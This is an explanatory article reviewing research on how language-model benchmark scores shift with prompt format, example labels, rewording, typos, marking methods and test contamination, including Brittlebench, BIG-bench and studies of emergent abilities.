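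The median spread in scores between prompt formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The spread between the best and worst scores grows with the number of formats tried, so it is hard to compare between studies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the spread over ten formats is on average about three standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4. This variation is still enough to affect comparisons between models, because a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. In 14% of cases where LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format. Both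 leads were statistically significant in about three quarters of these reversals. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats instead of a single figure.

### Wrong labels and invalid reasoning

Examples in a prompt can raise a model's score even when their labels are random, which suggests that the model doesn't learn the task from them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, with either correct or random labels. Random labels lowered scores by only 0–5 points for nearly all models, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. Scores with random labels generally stayed well above those without examples.

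Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from another source, most models lost 3–16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5–16 points when the model had to predict the label. Models given only the texts or only the labels scored about as badly as models given no examples, or worse. The examples seem to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels exist and how to lay out an answer.

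There are several reasons to think that the headline result understates the role of correct labels:

- Random labels are often right. With two labels, about half of them are correct by chance.
- Some of the models were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.
- Averages hide exceptions. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.
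- The study counts 12 models, but these are six models with two scoring methods each. GPT-3 took only six of the 26 tests.

In a harder test, where every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, while MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to learn from prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of having examples. Min and colleagues also cite a reply by Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversing the labels substantially lowers classification scores.

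Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, did a similar experiment with chains of thought. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on a lot of code, on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks. Each prompt had three solved examples in one of three styles: the answer alone, valid reasoning followed by the answer, or invalid reasoning followed by the same correct answer. One invalid example simplified "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that "English does not permit multiple negatives". In another, the reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

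Valid reasoning gave the highest average accuracy, followed closely by invalid reasoning and then by the answer alone, though the order varied by task. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in three of the original BBH prompts, which earlier researchers had used as valid reasoning. One gave −61 × −3 as 123, which is the correct answer to the whole problem, but the product is 183.

The experiment tested only one model, Codex, which is now several years old, and the invalid examples still contained a lot of useful information. The Boolean example began with the correct rules for brackets and operators, worked through the expression in stages and ended with the right answer. Codex could have copied this procedure and ignored the false step. The reasoning must at least be relevant, however. Min and colleagues cite an experiment with maths problems in which wrong equations did little harm,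 but reasoning taken from a different problem lowered scores significantly.

### Learning a task or recognising it

These results are relevant to whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it already knows. Brown and colleagues left this question open and described a range of possibilities. GPT-3 must have learned translation during pretraining, so examples of translation can only show it which skill to use. Unscrambling words or using an invented word is more likely to require the model to learn something new.

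Min and colleagues argue that whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt depends on what "learn" means. Their results suggest that models mostly don't work out from the examples which inputs go with which labels. Models do adapt to the format, the set of possible labels and the type of text, which improves their scores and counts as learning under a broader definition.

Reversed labels help to separate the two. A model that fully learned the reversed task would call every good review negative and score near 0% against the true labels, while one that only recognised the task as sentiment classification would score the same as before. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples, which is much closer to the second outcome. Recognition would also explain why, in BOSS, Amazon reviews helped a model classify tweets about as well as example tweets did.

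The evidence applies mainly to familiar tasks and to the models of 2020–2022. Min and colleagues point out that performance on artificial tasks may depend more on correct labels. They also conclude that if examples mostly bring out existing skills, few-shot prompting may fail on a task the model has never learned, and fine-tuning may be necessary.

### True few-shot evaluation

When scores vary this much, a tester can raise a model's result by trying many prompts and reporting the best. Suppose a tester tries all 24 orders of four examples, and the scores have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points. For 24 independent draws from a bell curve, the expected maximum is about 1.95 standard deviations above the mean:

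$$70 + 1.95 \times 5 \approx 80$$

Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. Suppose every order has a true accuracy of 70% and is scored on a small test of 84 items. The standard error is then 5 points, so the best order will score about 80% by luck alone, and it would score about 70% on new items. If some orders really are better, the top-scoring order may still beat the others on new items, but a user who has only four labelled examples has no reliable way to find it.

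Choosing a prompt by its score on the test items is an error because it inflates the reported score. Choosing it on a separate development set avoids this. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argue that even this isn't few-shot learning, because it uses many more labelled examples than the prompt contains. In their *true few-shot* setting, the tester must choose the prompt using only the few examples given. GPT-3's results don't meet this standard, since Brown and colleagues used development sets to choose the number of examples and, on some tasks, the scoring method.

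Perez and colleagues measured the difference on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. They gave nine models five examples and about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. To choose a prompt fairly, they used cross-validation. They hid one of the five examples, measured the probability the model gave to its correct answer with the other four in the prompt, and repeated this for each example. They also tried a related method that scores each example using only those before it.

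Prompts chosen in these ways scored 5–7 points below the best prompt and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. For most of the smaller models, the prompt it chose beat an average prompt only about 56% of the time. Using 40 examples instead of five did not clearly help.

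The gap of 5–7 points may be somewhat too large. Perez and colleagues appear to have identified the best prompt on the same items they used to score it, so its score is partly due to the kind of luck calculated above. Cross-validation's low success rate is still a problem for anyone with only a handful of examples.

They recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and how they chose among them, count all labelled examples used for any decision, and run the final test only once. They also warn against reusing settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark.

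### Whether examples still help

Prompt examples have become less useful for models that already reason step by step. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions. All prompts included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

With the standard marking program, the models scored higher on GSM8K with examples than without. The program took the last number in a reply as the answer, but without examples the models often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. After Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot scores were the highest. The examples had raised the original scores mainly by getting the models to end their replies in a way the program could read.

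With the corrected marking, examples gave strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B little or no benefit, regardless of which of seven methods was used to select the examples. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" did not lower Qwen2.5-72B's scores much, and sometimes raised them slightly. Worked solutions from stronger models helped more than traditional examples but rarely beat zero-shot prompting. Older and weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B, still gained significantly from examples, which fits the earlier findings. Cheng and colleagues ran each test once and attribute the small exceptions to chance without measuring how much scores vary between runs, so their results show that any benefit for strong models is small but do not rule one out.

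Examples in a prompt can lower the scores of models trained to write long chains of thought. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five such models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The examples included long written reasoning.

| Test | Fall in accuracy with one example | Fall with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6–16% | up to 35% |
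| GPQA Diamond | 1–5% | 4–8% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and the smaller falls could be chance, though the larger ones are less likely to be. Two of the models had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their lower scores.

Examples remain important for *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes reasoning scores as particularly sensitive to the quality and length of the examples. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, longer worked solutions generally raised scores, by amounts that varied between models. The developers chose examples that gave consistently strong results across several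 models.

The developers used no examples on harder problems, because a short worked solution can lead a model to reason too briefly. This affects comparisons, because two of the base models they tested, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did substantially worse without examples. The developers regard the zero-shot results as less informative for these two models. They follow part of Perez and colleagues' advice by disclosing how they chose their examples. But they chose examples for strong results, which Perez and colleagues call tuned few-shot learning. The scores therefore show what the models can do with a well-chosen prompt, and a user with a few untested examples should not expect the same results.

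## Rewording the question: two studies of 2026

The instruction at the top of a prompt also affects the score. Zhu and colleagues measured this in 2023 by changing the instructions but not the test items. Two 2026 studies test newer models with milder changes and reach conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that wording accounts for up to half of the variation in a model's results. The other found that models become robust without special effort once they are good at a task.

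### Attacks on the instruction

Zhu and colleagues wrote some instructions that describe the task ("Evaluate the sentiment of the given text") and others that give the model a role ("In the role of a sentiment analysis tool"). They used both kinds with and without three solved examples, which makes four types of prompt. For each model and dataset, they took the three best of ten wordings of each type, 12 prompts in all, and ran seven attacks on each. They tested 57 combinations of model and dataset, which gave 57 × 12 × 7 = 4,788 altered prompts. The 13 datasets range from sentiment and grammar to translation and mathematics.

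The table shows how each attack changed the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem", and the average performance drop rate (PDR) over all datasets.

| Attack | Change to the instruction | Average PDR |
|---|---|---|
| BertAttack (similar words) | "answer" becomes "sum" | 33% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | "instructor" becomes "prof", "answer" becomes "address" | 31% |
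| Translation into English from another language | "Compute the result of" | 22% |
| TextBugger (typos) | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| DeepWordBug (typos) | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| CheckList (random string) | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
| StressTest (irrelevant phrase) | adds "and false is not true" | 11% |

Replacing words lowered performance the most. On the mathematics dataset, TextFooler had the highest PDR of the seven attacks, at 49%. But some replacements changed the prompt's meaning, such as "Calculate the address", which is not an instruction to solve a problem. Five volunteers checked a sample of 100 altered prompts and accepted about 85% of them. They rejected one with the instruction to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing between them.

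The way Zhu and colleagues chose their prompts probably exaggerates the falls in score as well. They attacked only the best of their ten wordings, and a top-scoring prompt usually ranks first partly by luck, so even a sensible alternative would tend to score lower.

PDR varied far more between models than between attacks. It averaged 8% for Flan-UL2, a Google model trained on many tasks with instructions, 51% for Llama 2 and 69% for Vicuna, an open chatbot. On QNLI, which has two labels, Vicuna's PDR averaged 87%, so its average accuracy after the attacks was at most 13%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The altered instructions must often have stopped Vicuna from giving a usable label. This is a failure for anyone who relies on the output, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to do the task.

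Solved examples reduced the average PDR from about 33% to 21%, perhaps because they show the model what to do even when the instruction is garbled.

### Harmless changes to the question

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and revised it in October. They applied 15 kinds of change to the prompts of existing benchmarks, without searching for versions that would make a particular model fail. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) and GPQA (science questions). They also tested two of the open models on a programming benchmark and on GSM8K (school maths problems).

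The table shows how many percentage points the two commercial models lost on average over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. A negative number is a gain. Claude started from 78.6% and GPT-5 from 74.0%.

| Group | Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| | Small words such as "the" dropped | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| | Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| | Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 |
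| | Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| | Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Added context | A persona | 0.96 | 4.01 |
| | An emotional phrase | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| Padding at start and end | Quotation marks | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| | Spaces | −1.46 | −0.83 |
| | New lines | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| Paraphrase | Different words | 0.08 | 4.83 |
| | Different sentence structure | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| | Free rewording | −0.07 | 4.55 |

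The October revision summarises each group by its most damaging change. The mean drop across these four worst cases is 2.58 points for Claude and 5.13 for GPT-5. The mean drop across all the changes, as given in the March version, is smaller, at 1.48 points for Claude and 4.02 for GPT-5. The figures are also imprecise because there are only six benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 9.32-point loss from typos runs from about 4 to 17 points.

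Paraphrases hardly affected Claude or most of the open models when the prompt contained no examples. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and that a language model may make questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Questions reworded by people could be harder.

GPT-5's results follow a different pattern. Nine different changes, from splitting words to adding a persona, each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, while padding barely lowered it. Such similar losses suggest a common cause. GPT-5 may have depended on the benchmarks' exact wording, but adding a persona leaves the question's wording intact, so the cause could also be a difference in how the runs were set up. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that testers often choose to save money. Romanou and colleagues treat its scores as a lower bound on what it could do.

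It is less certain that the most damaging changes preserved the questions' meaning. Three AI experts rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. For the other changes, Romanou and colleagues relied on rules, such as never putting typos in equations, and on a model that measures how similar two texts are. The average similarity was 0.962, where identical texts score 1. A similarity score can easily stay high after a small change that matters, such as the loss of "not" or "before".

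On the programming test, some of the changes were clearly harmful. Splitting words also split the names in the code, and models copied the broken names into their answers, which then failed to run. Changes to words cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. On GSM8K, the same model's score rose from 53.8% to 65.6% with added context.

### Falls that come from the marking

On the multiple-choice benchmarks in *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B has the largest average drop when the prompt contains no examples, about 22 points when the prompt is put in quotation marks. This result appears only in the October revision. In the March version, a program compared the probabilities that an open model gave to the answer options. In the revision, the model could reason first, then had to put its answer between two tags so that a program could find it.

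| Llama 3.1 8B | Unaltered | With quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| March, no examples | 46.9% | 44.3% |
| March, with examples | 48.7% | 48.3% |
| October, no examples | 43.5% | 21.9% |
| October, with examples | 33.1% | 10.7% |

Random guessing on these benchmarks would score roughly 20–25%, so a score of 10.7% means that many replies contained no answer the program could read. The quotation marks seem to have disrupted the model's answer format much more than its knowledge. The revision may also have changed other parts of the set-up, such as the amount of padding, so the comparison isn't exact. With examples, quotation marks caused an even larger fall in the revision, lowering an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 76.7% to 49.4%.

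Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that marking explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 versions of the instructions and answer format. They compared the usual automatic marking with a *model judge*, a language model that is given the question and the correct answer and checks whether the reply matches. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% across the versions when the automatic marking compared the probabilities of the options. With a model judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

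For the competition problems in MATH, a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether two of them are equal gave results about as stable as the judge's.

The human check in the same study shows that wording still matters. Annotators marked replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 versions. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of questions, but its success depended on the wording for the other 27% (48% on GPQA). Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that wording has little effect. This is true of the average score, which hardly moves because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, but the cancelling doesn't help someone who asks one question in one way.

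### Splitting the variance

A fall in average accuracy misses these cancelling changes. Romanou and colleagues therefore looked at how each item's result varies. Score every answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let q_i be the share of wordings under which the model gets item i right, and p the average of q_i over all n items, which is the overall accuracy. The total variance of the scores is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts:

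$$p(1-p) \;=\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(q_i)}_{\text{item difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i(1-q_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

The first part is large when some items are much harder than others. The second is zero for an item the model gets always right or always wrong, and largest for an item it gets right half the time. The *brittleness score* is the wording part divided by the total. To score a model, Romanou and colleagues add up the wording parts from all benchmarks and divide by the sum of the totals.

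For example, on a test of 100 items, a model might get 90 right under every wording, 2 wrong under every wording, and each of the other 8 right under half the wordings. Its accuracy is 90% + 4% = 94%, so the total variance is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. The variance due to wording is 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02. Wording therefore accounts for 0.02 / 0.0564 = 35% of the variance, although it affects only 8 items.

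In *Brittlebench*, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Larger open models had no clear advantage over smaller ones.

These percentages are easy to misread as the share of answers that depend on wording, which is much smaller in the example. They are also upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once per item and wording, so any random variation between runs of the same prompt is counted as an effect of wording. They assumed in the March version that there was no such variation, but acknowledged in the revision that there may be some, especially in commercial models. The score also depends on which changes the tester includes, since a harsher set would increase the part attributed to wording.

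Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and for less on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have become about equally good at the content, so differences in wording matter more. Guessing would have the same effect. If a model guesses afresh each time on questions with four options, q_i is about 25% for every item, so no item is harder than another and wording accounts for all of the variance. GPQA is difficult enough to make this explanation plausible.

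### Changes in the ranking

People often use benchmarks to rank models, and a small change in wording can alter the order. The 63% figure for ranking changes in *Brittlebench* comes from the six open models and includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Three of these models had average scores between 46.9% and 48.7% in the March version, so swaps were likely.

A rank correlation better measures how far the order moved. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.94. If the top model drops to fourth place and the next three each move up one, it falls to 0.66.

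| Change | Rank correlation, no examples | Rank correlation, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free rewording | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Quotation marks | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| New lines | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Typos lowered every model's score by several points but changed the ranking less than new lines did, because the drops were more similar across models. Rankings were more stable with examples in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues also write that examples often make models more brittle, but their March averages give little support to this as a general rule. For four of the six open models, the mean drop in score was smaller with examples.

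Better scoring makes model rankings more stable across wordings, though less so on difficult tests. Hua and colleagues found that, for four open models, replacing probability scoring with a model judge raised the average rank correlation between pairs of wordings from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

### Robustness as a by-product of performance

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model's consistency depends mainly on how well it can do the task. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, from the film reviews of IMDb to GPQA. Each item appeared in 24 configurations:

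- two wordings of the instruction
- two or four solved examples
- no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or a random string at the start and end
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6 (temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of words)

An item counts as consistent only if the model gives the same answer to all 24 versions. On IMDb, the models had 95–97% accuracy and answered 81–94% of the items consistently. Both figures were much lower on harder datasets. Across all 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and a one-point rise in accuracy was associated with a 1.05-point rise in consistency.

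Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models will become robust on a task as they master it. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, and that practitioners could treat very high accuracy as a sign that a model is ready to use.

Accuracy and consistency are bound to be linked to some extent, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent a model would be if its errors fell at random. For a model with 97% accuracy, the chance of answering an item correctly in all 24 configurations would be 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. Real models were far more consistent than this baseline on every dataset. But this is a weak test, because errors fall at random only if every item is equally difficult, in which case wording accounts for all of the variance. Beating the baseline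 shows only that some items are harder than others.

The correlation also depends heavily on the wide range of accuracy across the datasets, from 34% to 97%. Models with the same accuracy could still differ greatly in consistency. The open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both had about 94% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, but the larger one answered 78% of the items consistently and the smaller one 56%. The smaller model gave only about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400, yet its answers to 44 of the 100 items varied between configurations.

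ToRR, an earlier benchmark on reading tables, has ten datasets and measures robustness differently, by how much the score for an item varies. Accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 across its datasets, but the link can disappear within a dataset. On the financial questions of FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness score (0.63). Under ToRR's measure, a model that always fails an item counts as perfectly robust on it.

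Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found that no setting had more than a tiny effect on average accuracy. This fits with the human check by Hua and colleagues, in which averages barely changed even though the results on individual questions did. The small effects on average accuracy therefore don't show that individual answers were stable.

### Why both findings can hold

The two studies use different denominators. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count the consistent items as a share of all items. Romanou and colleagues take the variance due to wording as a share of the total variance, and the total variance shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A few unstable items can therefore account for a large share of the variance even when they are a small share of the test. The first row below is the earlier example, and the second is a weaker model.

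| Always right | Always wrong | Right half the time | Accuracy | Items answered consistently | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 94% | 90–92% | 35% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 50–80% | 21% |

Consistency is given as a range because wrong answers to the same item can differ. The stronger model is more robust in the sense that matters to most users, since it has 8 unstable items and the weaker model has 20, yet it has the higher brittleness score. The score is therefore a poor way to compare models of different ability, though it correctly shows that wording accounts for a large part of the remaining uncertainty in the stronger model's results.

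The two studies also altered the prompts in different ways. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instruction and added noise, but they didn't put typos in the questions or drop small words, the two changes that hurt GPT-5 most. They left out closed models because of the cost, and say their findings may not extend to strong adversarial attacks. With 100 items per dataset, a consistency of 81% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Some of the inconsistency they measured must come from random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so their figures probably understate how stable the models are when only the wording changes.

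Their main finding is convincing for mild rewording, which usually doesn't change a model's answers on tasks that are easy for it. The advice to measure robustness less is harder to accept. Developers compare new models on tests that those models haven't mastered, where wording affects the results most. Even on BoolQ, a mastered task, two models with equal accuracy can differ by 22 points in consistency. A few runs with different wordings would reveal this difference.

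### Newer models and longer reasoning

Other 2026 results on paraphrases mostly agree with Claude's results in *Brittlebench*. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 of its items. On one part of the test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 36% to 34%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%, a difference of only four items.

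*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) asks models to choose between helping a living being and saving an object, such as a dog and a watercolour both out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of these prompts, and judges threw out 23 rewordings that broke a rule, for instance by adding a hazard. On the remaining 262, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in how often it helped the living being first. A language model wrote these rewordings too, so they may be tidier than what people would write.

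Typos still lower language models' accuracy, and reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on clean text with and without its thinking mode. With thinking on, keyboard typos lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, the largest fall of any leading model in the study. The test used 100 items, so it can't establish that reasoning makes models more fragile in general. Typos reduced accuracy most on GSM8K and least on BoolQ.

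Claude's chain of thought in *Brittlebench* suggests why reasoning might not help with altered questions. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of this reasoning from 0 to 100, and the ratings were about two points lower when the questions had been altered. Correct answers also tended to have higher-rated reasoning. They infer that reasoning protects a model only when the alteration hasn't damaged the reasoning itself. The link with correct answers is weak evidence for this, because GPT-5 could see the right answer while rating and may have marked down reasoning that reached a different one.

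The effect of reasoning also varies between models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the instructions given to vision-language models used as *reward models*, which score how well a sequence of actions carries out a task. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable.

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) adds false information to medical questions, which goes beyond rewording them. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), where the attack is the false information.

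| Model | Reasoning effort | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None → medium | 74.9% → 81.3% | 39.6% → 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low → high | 83.1% → 83.5% | 61.7% → 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Raised to medium | 71.0% → 77.6% | 37.5% → 54.0% |

More reasoning made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite better at the clean questions but much easier to mislead. The rule that robustness increases with performance therefore holds for harmless rewording but not for misleading content, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left for future work.

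## BIG-bench and BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, collects unfamiliar tasks, whereas the studies above mostly change the wording, source or prompt of a familiar one. About 450 contributors released it in 2022 with 204 tasks that they believed were too hard for the language models of the time. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), from the same year, consists of 23 of these tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater.

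### Tasks, scores and human raters

The subjects range from linguistics and child development to physics, social bias and software. In many tasks, the model picks from a list of options or writes a short answer. Others run over several turns, like twenty questions, or present a picture as rows of keyboard characters. The number of items also varies, and a task on logical arguments has only 32, so a score of 50% on it is uncertain by about 18 points either way.

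Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, count 39 preferred metrics across the benchmark. Two of them are important for what follows:

- *Multiple-choice grade* is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise.
- *Exact string match* is 1 if the model's answer is identical to the target, and 0 otherwise.

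To compare tasks, BIG-bench converts scores to a common scale on which 0 is poor and 100 is very good. The best models in the original 2022 results averaged less than 20.

Human raters also attempted many of the tasks, which gives an average human score for each. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models, with solved examples in the prompt, beat this average on 65% of tasks. A model can beat the average and still score low on the common scale if the raters also found the task hard. The average is a modest standard on tasks that need special knowledge. For example, a rater who reads no Persian can only guess at questions in Persian.

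### Three tasks

In *Boolean expressions*, the model must evaluate an expression such as "not ( ( not not True ) )". The innermost "not True" is False, so "not not True" is True, and the remaining "not" makes the whole expression False.

In *word unscrambling*, the model is given the letters of a word in the wrong order, such as "dnwiow", and has to write "window". Answers are scored by exact match, so "windows" gets no credit.

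*Geometric shapes* gives drawing instructions in SVG, a text format for images, and asks which shape they produce. For example:

> M 0,0 L 4,0 L 2,3 L 0,0

"M" places the pen at a point, and each "L" draws a straight line to the next one. Here three lines lead back to the starting point, so the shape is a triangle.

### Unusual tasks and measured shifts

Few developers train a model specifically to unscramble words or name shapes from SVG code, so a model that does these tasks well has probably generalised skills it learned from other text. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers call an ability "emergent" simply because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it.

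Measuring the effect of a distribution shift requires a score on each of two datasets. In BOSS, the gap between a model's scores on Amazon reviews and on tweets measures how much performance drops when the source of the text changes. BIG-bench has no in-distribution version of its tasks for comparison. If a model unscrambles 20% of words, the task may be unlike anything in the training data, the model may have misunderstood the request, or unscrambling may be hard for language models even with plenty of practice.

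An outside tester also can't confirm that a task is new to a given model, as with ChatGPT and the Flipkart reviews. BIG-bench therefore measures the breadth of a model's abilities, and a low score on it doesn't show a loss of robustness.

### The canary string

A task no longer tests how a model handles the unfamiliar if the model has trained on it. BIG-bench's creators tried to prevent this by placing a canary string, a unique marker, in the task files. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that discussions of the benchmark were meant to include the string too, so that developers could find and remove every document containing it from their training data. Later benchmarks adopted the idea, and many included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings so that existing filters would catch them.

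The string also works as a detector, because a model that can write it out has almost certainly seen it in training. But *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method depends on developers knowing about the string and choosing to act on it. It does not stop a developer who wants to train on the test data.

Some developers' filters evidently failed. The blog post *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4, could reproduce the string. This alone doesn't prove that they had trained on the tasks, because the string also appears in discussions and in other benchmarks. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4-base, which recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 tasks tested, including one on simple arithmetic. None of the four is in BBH, but anyone can download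 the BBH questions and answers from a public page, as *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) did for two BBH tasks.

### Sudden gains with scale

BIG-bench became the main evidence in a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion.

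Two members of the team sorted all 210 tasks then in BIG-bench by the shape of this line. Their lists contain the following numbers of tasks:

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 58 | Date understanding |
| Jump with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Word unscrambling |
| Jump with PaLM, a later Google model | 42 | Geometric shapes |
| No model better than chance | 45 | Navigate (following directions) |
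| Other, such as no relation to size | 40 | Boolean expressions |

By this count, 67 tasks showed a jump, nearly a third of the benchmark. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which kinds of task these were. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that "near chance" is a subjective judgement. The PaLM results are particularly hard to interpret because the family had only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), which is enough to show that the largest model is much better but not how abruptly performance improved.

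Size was not the only cause. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because of better training data. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that the largest PaLM's average score on 21 difficult BIG-bench tasks rose from 64.3 to 67.7, and its score on Navigate from 55.3 to 67.0, after a little further training with a different objective. The selection included tasks on which the original PaLM had done badly, so part of the gain could be luck.

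### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the models improve gradually and that the choice of metric makes the gain look sudden. If the correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of an exact match is p¹⁰ and the expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

| Accuracy per token | Exact matches | Wrong tokens per answer |
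|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 points to the exact-match score, while a rise half as large, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds 49 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true exact-match rate of 0.1% will most likely get none of 100 items right and appear to lack the ability.

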